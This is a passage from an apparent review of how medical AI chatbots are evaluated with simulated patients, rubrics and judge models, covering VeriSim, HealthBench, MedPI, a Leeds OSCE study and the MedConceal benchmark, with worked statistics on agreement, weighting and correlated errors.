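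Mansouri and colleagues' VeriSim has the same limitation. It adds six forms of what they call communication noise: poor memory, low health literacy, strong emotion, rambling or otherwise difficult communication, stigma and other social barriers, and mistaken reasoning, such as being certain of a diagnosis found online. Each form has five severity levels, from none to extreme. In the main experiment, each patient had two forms at levels between mild and severe.

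Seven open-weight models acted as the doctor for 300 cases. With noisy patients, their diagnostic accuracy fell by 15 to 25 percentage points and conversations became 34% to 55% longer. The best model's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 69.2%, and the weakest model's from 58.0% to 33.5%. All seven models are now old, so a current model might lose much less accuracy.

Mansouri and colleagues chose the severity levels, so the size of the drop partly reflects their choice. Some of the drop may also be unavoidable, because a patient who withholds a symptom gives any doctor less information. It would help to know how physicians do with the same noisy patients. In 38.2% of the failures the researchers analysed, the model did not ask the patient to explain an everyday phrase such as "sugar problems", and these look like real failures of communication.

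Shawon and colleagues isolated the effect of wording by giving 60 simulated patients the same medical facts at three levels of health literacy. They tested a chatbot that takes a patient's history and recommends an antidepressant. The chatbot matches the patient's words to a list of standard medical concepts, and only the top match for each reaches the part that makes the recommendation.

| Health literacy | Example of the patient's wording | School grade level of replies | Correct concept ranked first |
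|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | "my morning pill" for "my nerves" | 3.6 | 47.6% |
| Functional | "I take Prozac every morning" | 7.6 | 69.6% |
| Proficient | "I'm on fluoxetine, 20 milligrams daily" | 11.9 | 81.9% |

The recommendations also got worse as literacy fell, so the chatbot's overall performance depends on who uses it. In a clinic where 60% of patients had limited literacy, 30% functional and 10% proficient, it would rank the right concept first about 58% of the time. With 10% limited, 40% functional and 50% proficient, the figure would be about 74%.

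Shawon and colleagues had not yet compared their simulated conversations with real ones, and GPT-4.1 played both the patient and the chatbot. The true gap could be larger, because real patients with limited literacy may describe their medicines in ways that GPT-4.1 would not, or smaller, because they may correct a misunderstanding more readily than the simulator does.

### Reacting to a good or bad question

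Suppose a rubric gives a point if the doctor model finds out that the bus driver fears for her job. A guarded simulator might reveal the fear 60% of the time after a tactful question and 10% after a clumsy one, while a talkative simulator might reveal it 95% and 90% of the time. Every transcript from either simulator might pass for human, but with the talkative one, good and bad interviewers would score nearly the same on this item.

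A standard approximation shows how much this matters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two success rates, p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about

n = 7.84 × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)²

conversations with each doctor model. That is about 10 with the guarded simulator and about 430 with the talkative one. Running 430 conversations is cheap, but with a true difference of only five points, a small quirk in the simulator or the rater could easily reverse the result.

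A realism test cannot detect this problem, because the grader never sees how the patient would have answered a different question. In the November comparison, the doctor's lines were fixed in advance, so the models' answers were directly comparable with the humans', but the simulated patient's answers could not change what the doctor asked next.

A simulated patient can also disclose information in response to wording that only sounds empathetic. One of VeriSim's example patients at first denies drinking alcohol, then admits it after "empathetic probing", and what counts as empathetic depends on the language model playing the patient. If "That must be frightening" is enough, a doctor model can get the admission with a stock phrase, and the test will count it as successful elicitation. The same problem can arise in any test where the simulator is designed to withhold a concern.

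Few simulators aim to make the patient's reactions realistic. *EmoPatient* (2026), which describes a simulator for palliative care training, says that existing systems have generally not been designed or tested with emotional change during a conversation as a main target. VeriSim's patients can become more distressed as a conversation goes on, but Mansouri and colleagues leave changing the severity of the noise as rapport develops to future work. *PATIENT-Ψ* (2024), one of the two frameworks in PSI-Bench, instructs the model to reveal deeper concerns gradually, as a real patient would.

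That instruction does not seem to have been enough. Throughout the first 16 turns, more than 40% of the human patients in PSI-Bench were still going over the same problem without much reflection. The simulated patients had mostly moved on by about the third turn, and their positive messages were increasing quickly by the fourth. The same thing happened with a different model as the counsellor.

If the patient recovers no matter what the counsellor says, the recovery is not evidence that the counsellor did well. But Hoang and colleagues did not use a deliberately bad counsellor, so the patients may have been responding to competent help, but much too quickly.

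*CPM-MultiAgent* (2026) presents a simulator that updates the patient's emotions in response to what the other person says. Four judge models gave it average scores of 3.74 to 4.79 out of 5 for overall quality when it responded to a single controlled remark, but 2.85 to 3.41 for whole conversations led by students. Human experts rated both at about 4.2. The experts' scores may have been too high, or the judge models' scores too low. *PatientAct* (2026), which compares four simulators of mental health clients, also reports that a judge model ranked the simulators differently from human raters.

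A better test would stop a consultation at the same point with a patient actor and with the simulator, ask either a tactful or a clumsy question, and record whether the patient opens up. Repeating this over many cases would show whether the choice of question changes how often the patient opens up by about the same amount with the simulator as with actors. Actors are not real patients, but medical schools already rely on them to respond differently to good and bad interviewing.

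### The patient as part of the measuring instrument

Yanagita (2026), published in November, reports a trial at Chiba University Hospital in Japan. Forty-eight fifth-year medical students each interviewed a human playing the patient and a text simulator based on GPT-4o, taking histories for depression and appendicitis. Half the students started with the human and half with the simulator, with at least three days between sessions. Two specialists rated the interviews using items from a standard form for observing clinical skills.

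The students scored 23.9 on average with the human and 22.7 with the simulator, a difference of 1.24 points, or about 0.7 of a standard deviation. They reported about the same satisfaction and rapport with each, and felt they engaged more actively with the simulator.

The reported figures also allow a rough estimate of whether the same students did well in both sessions. If s is the standard deviation of the scores (1.7 for both patients) and s<sub>d</sub> is the standard deviation of each student's difference between the two, then the correlation is

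r = 1 − s<sub>d</sub>² / (2s²)

The t statistic of 3.7 for 48 students gives s<sub>d</sub> = 1.24 × √48 / 3.7, or about 2.32, so r is about 0.07. A student's score with the human patient barely predicted the same student's score with the simulator.

With so few students, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.35. Students may also have improved between sessions, which would lower the estimate. Two interviews are a small sample of a student's ability, so scores might have changed nearly as much between two sessions with the same human. Still, a change in students' ranking would be harder to correct than a constant difference of 1.24 points, which could be added back.

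The simulated patient is therefore part of the test, along with the rubric and the rater. A developer who replaces one patient simulator with another cannot compare new scores with old ones until some of the same doctor models have talked to both simulators. Schmidgall and colleagues found that scores changed slightly when they changed which model played the patient.

The Chiba trial cannot show why the scores differed. The students spoke to the human patient but typed to the simulator, so they could hear a tone of voice and see a face only with the human, which Yanagita suggests may have contributed. The human patient was also a physician, who may have been better than an ordinary actor at recognising what a student was trying to ask. The specialists could presumably tell which kind of interview they were rating.

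The timing of feedback also differed. The physician gave it immediately after each interview, so students could use advice from their first case in their second. With the simulator, they received it only after finishing both cases.

Two more groups would separate some of these causes. One would type to a human patient, as the doctors did in AMIE's first trial, and the other would speak to a simulator with a voice. If scores from typing to a human matched those from typing to the simulator, the text format would be the likely cause.

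### What simulators are good for

The first practical argument for simulators is their lower cost. Cook, Overgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Patients Using Large Language Models*, present language models as a cheaper and more scalable alternative to older computer-based patients. In Nottingham and Lincoln, the talking simulator cost about half as much per student as actors did. The savings are larger in tests of AI systems, where developers may want thousands of conversations for every new version.

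Repeatability may matter more. Shawon and colleagues simulated the same 60 patients at three levels of health literacy while keeping everything else fixed, which an actor could hardly do. They found that the antidepressant chatbot struggles with people who don't know the names of their medicines. Its developers could now make it ask a clarifying question and test the change on the same patients.

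Simulators can also play patients whom it would be difficult or wrong to recruit, such as a person having a stroke. When Mohammadi and colleagues tested their psychiatric interviewer with human volunteers, the system's safety mechanism ended some interviews, and the researchers excluded four that had stopped early. *MATRIX* (2025) describes a simulator built around hazardous scenarios. Its developers checked its realism with experts and in a workshop with patients and the public. The simulated users in SIM-UT play down or explain away the risk that a chatbot has identified, as a frightened person might.

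These uses rely on simulators mainly to find failures, which takes less realism than showing that a chatbot works well. If a chatbot tells a simulated stroke patient to lie down, the developer has found a fault, as long as at least one real patient might plausibly have written the same messages. But to claim that the chatbot is safe, the developer has to know that the simulated patients cover the ways real patients talk.

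A system could also succeed in a simulated test because the patient's wording reveals the right answer, unless someone removes that wording first. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* describes a validation study for which the researchers had to check the conversations for wording that implied how urgently the patient needed care. They removed it by hand so that it would not influence the physicians reviewing the cases.

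## HealthBench and MedPI, in which models mark conversations against rubrics

When a language model plays the patient, marking is the slowest remaining step, and developers increasingly use a language model for that too. The best-known medical test of this kind is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 physicians from 60 countries helped produce HealthBench's 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 criteria. *TheraAgent* (2026) reports that the work took a year.

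Each conversation ends with a message from the user, who may be a member of the public or a health professional. The system under test writes one reply, the judge model marks it, and the test ends. If the reply asks the bus driver what worries her most, the judge can credit the question, but the test doesn't show how she would have answered or what the system would have done with her answer.

Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria recur across many. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) explains how OpenAI sorted the criteria along five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. The conversations fall into seven themes, such as emergencies and users who leave out important details.

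### How HealthBench turns criteria into a score

Every criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. The judge, GPT-4.1 in OpenAI's version, receives the conversation, the reply and one criterion, and decides whether the reply meets it. It then does the same for the next criterion in a separate request. The score is

score = points from all criteria met / total of the positive points available

The score for a single conversation can be negative. A model's overall score is the average over all conversations, and an average below 0 counts as 0.

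Suppose the rubric for the bus driver's first message gives 7 points for asking about chest pain and fainting, 5 for asking what she is afraid of and 3 for plain language, and has a negative criterion that takes away 6 for telling her that her heart is fine. A reply that asks about chest pain and fainting in plain language, but also tells her that her heart is fine, gets 7 + 3 − 6 = 4 points out of a possible 15, or 0.27. Without the false reassurance, it would get 10/15, or 0.67, even though it never asks what she is afraid of.

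The weights strongly affect the score. Ravichandran and colleagues give the example of a haemophilia patient whose blood pressure is falling. The rubric awards 10 points for telling the user at once to call for help and deducts 10 for failing to do so. It also awards 7 points for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. A reply that mentioned fluids but gave no dose and did not tell the user to call for help scored 7 − 10 = −3 out of 25, or −0.12. One more sentence telling the user to call for help at once would have raised the score to 17/25, or 0.68. Giving that advice so much weight may be right when a patient is bleeding heavily, but the rubric counts its omission twice.

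Other rubrics contain plain mistakes. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), which adapts HealthBench for Japan, reports a HealthBench criterion that deducted 8 points for desirable first aid, and a rubric that awarded 7 points for stopping a medication but also deducted 10 for it.

In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) examined a subtler problem in HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark of 525 conversations with clinicians. Some of its criteria give full points for doing "at least one of the following". Dixit and Hosseini split each of these criteria into separate items, divided the points equally and had the same judge mark the same replies again. Scores on the affected conversations fell by 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model and the judge, but the ranking of six models did not change. Dixit and Hosseini point out that a physician may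 have meant that any one item was enough, so the lower scores are not necessarily more accurate. Still, if a change of format can move scores this much, a percentage score is not a fixed measure of how good a model's replies are.

### Comparing the judge with physicians

OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with physicians' verdicts. Borgohain and Mariathas reanalysed the data in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026). The data contain 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians about whether a reply met a criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians roughly as well as they agreed with each other.

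OpenAI reported this agreement as a macro-F1 of 0.709. The F1 score for "met" combines the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that were right with the share of true "met" cases that the judge found. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) defines macro-F1 as the plain average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met".

Averaging the two F1 scores prevents a judge from scoring well just by being generous. The physicians answered "met" 77% of the time, so a judge that always answered "met" would agree with them that often, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.43 (the average of 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met"). GPT-4.1 scored well above that but still far below 1. Agreement among the physicians was also modest, since a 22.5% disagreement rate with 77% "met" verdicts implies a kappa of roughly 0.36.

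Little of this disagreement arose because some physicians were stricter than others. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, differences between criteria for 15.8%, and the particular case for the remaining 81.8%. Physicians disagreed most, on 30.0% of cases, when the criterion concerned seeking missing context, the part of HealthBench closest to elicitation.

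This comparison covered only the 34 consensus criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* applied HealthBench rubrics to Google's AI-written health summaries, and 35,028 of the 41,180 criteria (85%) were specific to one conversation. The published agreement figure therefore does not directly measure agreement on most of the marks that make up a score.

The Japanese version, published in November 2026, helps fill this gap. It has 79 consultations and 1,022 criteria. For nearly every consultation, two physicians independently marked one reply against the full rubric. They agreed on 75.6% of 911 items, with a kappa of 0.51, and their scores for the same reply differed by an average of 0.235 on a scale from 0 to 1.

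Hisada and colleagues then resolved the disagreements in a physician-led review and compared nine judge configurations with the resulting answers. All nine scored above 0.756, which is what physicians scored against each other on the same kind of F1 measure. The best, a small open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 0.851.

This does not show that the judges were better than physicians. Each judge was up against the settled answers, while each physician was up against another fallible physician. If a physician matches the settled answer with probability a, and the two make mistakes independently, they agree with each other with probability

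a² + (1 − a)² = 0.756

which gives a ≈ 0.86. A single physician would then have matched the settled answers about as often as the best judge did. If physicians tend to make the same mistakes, the true figure is lower than 0.86, and the judge may be slightly ahead.

### Where scores stand

In 2025, OpenAI reported HealthBench scores of 32.0% for GPT-4o and 59.8% for o3. The company still uses the benchmark to track its progress, according to its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*. In September 2026, it corrected the HealthBench figures in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) because it had configured the evaluation wrongly.

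The recent Japanese results compare 18 models, although Hisada and colleagues warn against comparing these scores with English HealthBench scores. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first with 62.7%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 61.3% and GPT-6.1-Sol with 57.4%. The lowest score was 28.5%. Across all models, the average score was lowest for context awareness (37.9%) and highest for instruction following (71.7%). The ranking on communication quality correlated only weakly with the overall ranking (rank correlation of 0.33), so a model's total score is a poor guide to how well it communicates.

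Models can outscore doctors on these tests. On HealthBench Professional, doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7%, while GPT-5.4 in a version of ChatGPT built for clinicians scored 59.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The model's replies may have been better, but a criterion that requires "at least one of" several items also favours replies that mention many things, and a busy clinician may write only what a colleague needs.

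The original HealthBench favours full replies too. In the Japanese version, 442 criteria concern completeness and only 75 concern communication quality. A longer reply has more chances to meet the completeness criteria, even if the judge is not biased towards length.

### MedPI, in which every part is a model

HealthBench stops before the patient can respond. *MedPI* (Fajardo, Proniakin and colleagues, 2026), a five-layer test published in January, lets the patient reply and uses language models as patient, doctor and judge.

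MedPI's first layer is a synthetic medical record listing diagnoses, medicines, allergies and test results. In the second layer, a patient simulator turns the record into memories, each labelled with its importance and its emotional tone across 27 emotions. After each message from the doctor, another model updates the patient's emotions, and the simulator selects what the patient says and withholds. The third layer sets the task by combining a reason for the visit, such as asthma, with an aim, such as advice about medicines. The fourth is a rubric of 105 dimensions, each scored from 1 (clearly deficient) to 4 (exemplary) by the fifth layer, the judge.

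For each of 29 categories, the judge model first reads the transcript and writes a discussion in the style of an expert committee whose members may disagree. A scoring model then reads both and marks each dimension in the category. All the judges are from Google's Gemini 2.5 family.

Several dimensions deal with how the doctor treats the person.

| Dimension | What the judge assesses |
|---|---|
| Empathy | Tone and sensitivity in acknowledging emotions or concerns |
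| Responsiveness | Identifying, ranking and responding to the concerns the patient raises |
| Adaptability | Fitting the style of communication to the situation and the patient |
| State sensitivity | Detecting confusion, fatigue or distress and changing tone, depth or pace |
| Personalization | Tailoring replies to the patient's context, concerns and needs |
| Question management | Asking clear, single, relevant questions in a logical order |
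| Turn pacing | Pausing for the patient instead of delivering monologues |

State sensitivity comes closest to human modelling because it measures whether the doctor noticed a change in the patient and acted on it. The judge sees only the transcript, though MedPI computes the patient's emotions after every message. Fajardo and colleagues could have compared these emotions with the doctor model's reading of the patient. State sensitivity could then have been checked against a known answer instead of relying on the judge's impression, at least for the simulated patient.

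The MedPI paper criticises earlier simulators for being too cooperative and revealing important information too early. Yet in its own sample conversation, a patient with epilepsy opens by saying that she worries about her memory and her work and wants to keep her job. The doctor model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, replies that her concern about her memory, work and independence is understandable. The reply is suitable and probably earns marks for empathy and responsiveness, but the model only had to repeat what she had just written.

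Fajardo and colleagues ran 7,097 conversations between nine models and 366 simulated patients. OpenAI's three models (GPT-5, o3 and gpt-oss-120b) scored highest in six of seven broad areas, all but communication. They and Grok 4 scored 20% or less on conciseness, redundancy, turn pacing and question management. Llama 3.3 did much worse than the others in medical competence and managing treatment. The models are all old now, so the results are more useful for judging the test than for choosing a system.

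GPT-5's scores of 60% to 70% for core medical competence and for safety correspond to average marks of about 2.8 to 3.1 on a 1-to-4 scale. The percentages look mediocre because they come from stretching that scale so that 1 becomes 0% and 4 becomes 100%. A doctor who got a 3 on every dimension would score 67%.

The main finding, that all the models were poor at differential diagnosis (listing and ranking the possible causes), is also weaker than it appears. MedPI marks this only when the patient's aim is a diagnosis, as it was for 24 of the 366 patients. Half of these had booked an appointment for anxiety and half for depression, and the doctor model was given the reason for the booking. A good doctor might consider thyroid disease without giving an anxious patient a list of other possible causes, but the judge could credit only the alternatives that appeared in the chat.

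Fajardo and colleagues call the judges calibrated in the abstract, but acknowledge among the limitations that the judges' agreement with medical experts across the 105 dimensions is unknown. They designed MedPI so that experts can mark a sample of conversations, yet they report no comparison of experts' marks with the judges'.

### Whether 105 dimensions measure 105 things

MedPI has 105 dimensions, but each conversation receives marks on only 55 to 62 of them. Forty-six apply to every conversation, and the other 59 apply only when the patient has a particular aim. Several dimensions overlap. Eight, in different categories, are called "personalization", and a long-winded reply can lose marks on conciseness, redundancy, relevance and brevity, cognitive load, and turn pacing.

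Correlations between the dimensions would show how many separate qualities the rubric measures, much as Desai and colleagues used correlations to compare whole benchmarks. If the marks for empathy and state sensitivity almost always rise and fall together, the second mark adds little information to the first.

When k dimensions all correlate with each other at r, a single common factor accounts for this share of the variance in their scores:

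(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If every pair of MedPI's 46 general dimensions had a correlation of 0.5, the first principal component would explain 51% of the variance (23.5/46). With a correlation of 0.1, it would explain 12%. This common factor might reflect real all-round ability or how polished the text looks.

Random error in the marks makes correlations look smaller than they are. To correct for this, researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If two dimensions correlate at 0.72 and each has a reliability of 0.8, the corrected correlation is 0.72/0.8 = 0.9, and it would be hard to argue that the two dimensions measure different things.

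MedPI's marking method could push correlations in the other direction. Empathy, clarity and adaptability belong to the same category, so the scoring model reads the same committee discussion before it marks each of them. If an opening comment in that discussion describes the doctor as warm and attentive, all three marks may rise. Examiners of human candidates call this the halo effect. One remedy is to have different judges mark empathy and clarity. A correlation that remains is more likely to come from the conversation, provided the judges don't share the same marking habits.

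Fajardo and colleagues do not report these correlations, but they have released the marks for every conversation, so anyone could calculate them. Strong correlations would undermine the detailed profiles, in which a model appears strong in medical knowledge and weak in adaptive dialogue. The total score could still be useful, because a test of one general quality needs items whose marks correlate.

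### ChatGPT as patient, doctor and examiner

In *AI-simulated clinical consultations*, Saggar, Dimitrova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-3.5 play the patient or parent, the doctor and the examiner, with separate instructions for each role. The Leeds team used four paediatric stations from a mock OSCE for fourth-year medical students. The stations involved a mother worried that the MMR vaccine causes autism, a baby with meningitis, a child with a harmless heart murmur, and a teenager who had harmed herself. Three paediatric consultants and three patient volunteers with OSCE experience assessed the four conversations, checking the model's performance in each role.

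Six assessors each rated the doctor's empathy in four conversations, and 20 of the 24 ratings were favourable. But in their written comments, assessors called some of the doctor's replies formulaic and lacking personalization. The patient volunteers noted that it sometimes seemed to be ticking boxes, moving to its next question when it could have let the patient elaborate. People can evidently rate a conversation as empathetic while noticing that much of the wording would suit anybody.

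The simulated patients made the doctor's work easy. The teenager gave a full account of her self-harm as soon as the doctor asked what had happened, though a real teenager would probably have hesitated. Clinicians also found the patients too easily persuaded. The child's father repeated the doctor's sentence almost word for word, agreeing that it was a relief his son had had no more symptoms.

At first the examiner marked very leniently, so Saggar and colleagues told it to be strict. Its average kappa with the three clinicians on individual marking criteria was then 0.39, compared with 0.33 between the clinicians. It was less successful with overall grades. At least two clinicians gave the same grade at three of the four stations. The examiner matched that grade for the meningitis case but gave a lower one for the vaccine and heart murmur cases. A pass mark from such an examiner therefore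 depends partly on one instruction in its prompt.

The study used one conversation per station and a model from 2023, so it cannot show how well current models would do. It is still useful because people checked all three parts, and nobody has reported doing that for MedPI.

### Why agreement does not establish validity

These studies validate the judge in the same way, by comparing its marks with those of clinicians.

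| Test | Clinicians with each other | Judge with clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, 34 shared criteria | Disagreed on 22.5% of cases | Macro-F1 0.709, about the same as between physicians |
| Japanese version, full rubrics | Kappa 0.51 | Kappa 0.70, with the settled answers |
| Leeds, station criteria | Mean kappa 0.33 | Mean kappa 0.39 |
| MedPI | Not reported | Not reported |

A high figure in the last column means that a judge can replace a clinician who marks with a rubric. It doesn't show that the clinician's marks measured human modelling, since both may be rewarding the same stock phrase.

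The same applies to length and warmth. After allowing for repeated use of the same criteria, Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians were no more likely to disagree about long replies than short ones. One would expect this result whether length had no effect on the physicians or impressed them all equally.

In one case from the Japanese study, replies were marked accurately against a rubric that was wrong for the user. The original user was in Brazil and described acute chest pain. The literal translation of the rubric still required the Brazilian emergency numbers, although the user was now writing in Japanese. Claude Opus 5.5 told the user to call 119, Japan's ambulance number, and scored 0.51. The same reply scored 0.84 when the rubric was adapted for Japan. Across 18 models with three replies each, none of the 54 replies earned the points for the emergency call under the translated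 rubric, while 48 did under the adapted one. Measuring agreement between raters would not have revealed the error, because two careful raters using the translated rubric would both have withheld those points from all 54 replies.

Rankings differed less between the two versions than the marks for single replies did. The 18 models came out in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.82), although 14 scored higher on the adapted version and four scored lower. But the marks still matter, because a particular reply can help or harm a patient, and a hospital that sets a minimum score needs models' scores to be accurate.

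### What judge models miss and what may sway them

A better way to test a rubric is to change one thing in a reply and check whether the score moves. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took model-written replies to questions from HealthBench and two similar benchmarks and had another model insert one medical error into each, keeping the rest of the text the same. The errors included wrong doses, missed drug interactions and advice to wait when the patient needed urgent care. Twelve clinical reviewers checked 117 of the altered HealthBench replies, and in 80.3% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the treatment.

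The rubrics often gave the altered reply the same score as the original. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high barely changed the score. The judge may have read the reply correctly, because it marks only what the criteria mention and no criterion covered that dose. Such gaps matter more now that some developers also use rubric scores as training rewards.

The same method would suit human modelling. A researcher could take a reply that recognises the bus driver's fear of losing her job, replace that fear with a plausible but wrong one, such as a fear of dying as her father did, and keep every sympathetic phrase. If the score stayed the same, the rubric would be measuring sympathetic wording.

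Longer replies may score higher because the judge favours length itself, or because the rubric contains many criteria that only a long reply can meet. Farrow and colleagues cite a study by Sharma which found that HealthBench scores changed strongly when sentences were negated but far less when irrelevant material was added. Padding alone therefore seems to raise HealthBench scores little. Relevant additions may raise them more, since many of the criteria concern completeness. MedPI's judges gave lower marks for long-windedness on the dimensions that covered it, but the OpenAI models they found long-winded still led in most areas.

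A judge model's preference for its own style is harder to detect, because it may rate models from the same family highly when their answers really are better. Differences in strictness are also easy to mistake for this preference. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, compared GPT-5.1 as a judge with one adjusted to match physicians. GPT-5.1 marked fewer criteria as met than the adjusted judge did for all 11 models, which lowers scores but doesn't in itself favour any model.

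Comparing marks from two judges of different model families can separate strictness from favouritism. Suppose judge A gives 70 to model A, from its own family, and 60 to model B, from judge B's family, while judge B gives them 60 and 58. Judge B is stricter, but strictness affects both of a judge's marks, so it cancels out when we look at the gap between them. Model A leads by 10 points under judge A and by 2 under judge B, and the 8-point difference is the two judges' combined favouritism.

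MedPI used only Gemini judges, so this calculation isn't possible there. Fajardo and colleagues acknowledge that favouritism may have affected their results, though any favouritism was not strong enough to put Gemini 2.5 Pro first. Hisada and colleagues repeated part of their marking with a Gemini model in place of Qwen. The two judges gave the same verdict on 86.0% of items, and the main conclusions held.

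The Leeds assessors, who were human, gave favourable ratings to a formulaic doctor. This is the most direct evidence available here on how fluent empathy is scored, and it suggests that a model trained to match human raters would learn to rate the same sentences favourably.

### When the three parts share their mistakes

When people run the examination, the patient actor and the examiner provide partly independent checks on the candidate. If a candidate tells the bus driver that she must be frightened about her heart, an actor who knows the role can answer "Not really". If the actor doesn't correct the candidate, the examiner may still notice that the candidate never found out about her job.

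Related language models may fail both checks because they learned from similar text. The doctor model may write the usual sympathetic sentence, and the patient model may then thank the doctor and open up, as people in such text usually do. The judge model sees sympathy followed by disclosure and gives a high mark. Each step looks reasonable in the transcript. In the Leeds study, the simulated father repeated the doctor's words, which shows how readily two copies of a model go along with each other.

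Suppose the patient simulator and the judge each have a 20% chance of accepting a stock phrase as real understanding. The probability that both do so is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is 0.2 and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated, the result is 0.04. With a correlation of 0.5 it is 0.12, three times as high, and with a correlation of 1 it is 0.20, so the second check is worthless.

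Adding judges from the same family does not solve this, because averaging reduces only the errors that differ between judges, not the ones they share. MedPI's committee offers even less protection than separate judges would, because one model writes every member's opinion.

A developer can reduce the problem by using different model families for the simulator, the doctor model and the judge, although these may have learned from much of the same text. Replacing one part at a time with a person in a sample of conversations would be more informative. If scores fall when an actor replaces the simulator and the other two parts stay the same, the simulator was making the test easier.

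### The case for judge models

Physicians are in some respects a poor alternative to judge models. Agreement between two physicians reaches a kappa of about 0.5 on the Japanese rubrics and is lower in the other studies. Physicians are also expensive. OpenAI needed 186 of them for its 60,896 judgments, whereas a judge model can mark tens of thousands of criteria for each new version of a system.

Judge models are also fairly consistent. When Hisada and colleagues had their judge model mark the same replies twice on unchanged criteria, 7.3% of the verdicts changed. Dixit and Hosseini found that different judge models agreed closely on whether replies met the criteria (kappas of 0.74 to 0.88), but hardly agreed on which criteria were badly written (0.08 to 0.30).

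The strongest argument for marking against rubrics is that a well-written criterion leaves the judge little to decide. Farrow and colleagues tested this with 490 pairs of correct and incorrect medical answers and three judges of differing ability. The judges differed considerably in how often they scored the correct answer higher when they used one general rubric for every question, but much less when each question had its own detailed rubric.

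Most of the benefit came from criteria that named a specific fact to check. When Farrow and colleagues removed these criteria, the correct and wrong answers tied in 39% of hard pairs, up from 3.6%. "Shows empathy" lets a judge reward any warm sentence, whereas "Finds out that the patient is afraid of losing her job as a bus driver" requires that specific fact, so a cheap model could probably mark it as well as a consultant.

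But a rubric writer has to know about the fear to write that criterion. The physicians who wrote HealthBench's rubrics had only the user's messages, so they could not name a fear the user had withheld. MedPI's patient records, like PatientSim's profiles, have no entry for what the patient fears.

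## MedConceal, a test of finding concerns the patient does not volunteer

*MedConceal* (Han, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in April, supplies the entry that those records lack. Each of its 300 patients has a written list of hidden concerns. The doctor, who may be a person or a language model, never sees the list and has to uncover the concerns by talking to a patient simulator. Because the list exists before the conversation starts, researchers can compare it with what the doctor concluded.

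Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018) surveyed 4,510 American adults online for *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*. Most said they had withheld medically relevant information from a clinician, especially when they disagreed with a recommendation or had misunderstood instructions. Common reasons were not wanting to be judged and not wanting to hear how harmful their behaviour was.

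### From forum posts to hidden concerns

MedConceal's cases come from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people describe medical problems and doctors reply. Moderators check the doctors' credentials. Han and colleagues looked for long exchanges between a patient and a doctor because these are more likely to reveal concerns. They used a GPT model to pick the 300 with the most common conditions, then turned each exchange into a patient profile. In the simulation, the doctor sees only a short chart with a description of the patient, the reason for the visit and the medical history. The simulator also has the hidden concerns, which fall into four categories.

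| Category | What it covers | What the bus driver might be hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation or misconceptions | Wrong beliefs about a diagnosis, treatment or risk | She thinks heart tablets would make her fall asleep at the wheel |
| Emotional discomfort or fear | Fear, anxiety, shame, stigma | She is ashamed of being ill |
| Communication barriers | Trouble disclosing concerns or understanding advice | She did not follow the last doctor's explanation and never said so |
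| Financial or insurance-related concern | Cost, insurance, transport, disruption to work | She would lose her job if she had to stop driving |

The benchmark has two tasks. In the confirmation task, the doctor talks to the patient and then writes down each hidden concern, with its category and a short description. In the intervention task, the doctor also sees what the patient wants to do and which plan the patient should accept. The doctor has to find and address the main concern keeping the patient from accepting that plan.

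Han and colleagues recruited 159 clinicians through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They had ten minutes for each conversation and averaged 8.2 turns. The five models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen-3.5-9B and two medical models, Doctor-R1 and OpenBioLLM-8B. Each model did every task twice, once with eight turns and once with up to 20. All five models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to current models.

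### What makes the simulated patient disclose

Simulated patients tend to say too much. Mohammadi and colleagues tried to prevent this in their simulated psychiatric patients, and *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) lists oversharing among the most common problems. A simple remedy is to reveal a fact only when the doctor asks about it. The simulator in *ResidencyRL* (2026) does this for background details such as medicines, but its patients raise their stated concerns without being asked.

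In MedConceal, disclosure depends on how the doctor talks. After each of the doctor's turns, a language model, GPT-5-mini, scores the turn from 0 to 1 on ten features. These include inviting the patient to talk about worries, leaving room for an answer, acknowledging emotion and explaining why a treatment is needed. A statistical formula combines the ten scores with a measure of how far the doctor's words overlap with the wording of the hidden concern. The result is p, the estimated probability that this turn would draw that concern out. The simulator then updates its running evidence, E, for the concern:

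E<sub>next</sub> = aE + (1 − a)p

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old evidence carries over. The patient discloses the concern when E reaches a threshold or stays above a lower one for several turns in a row.

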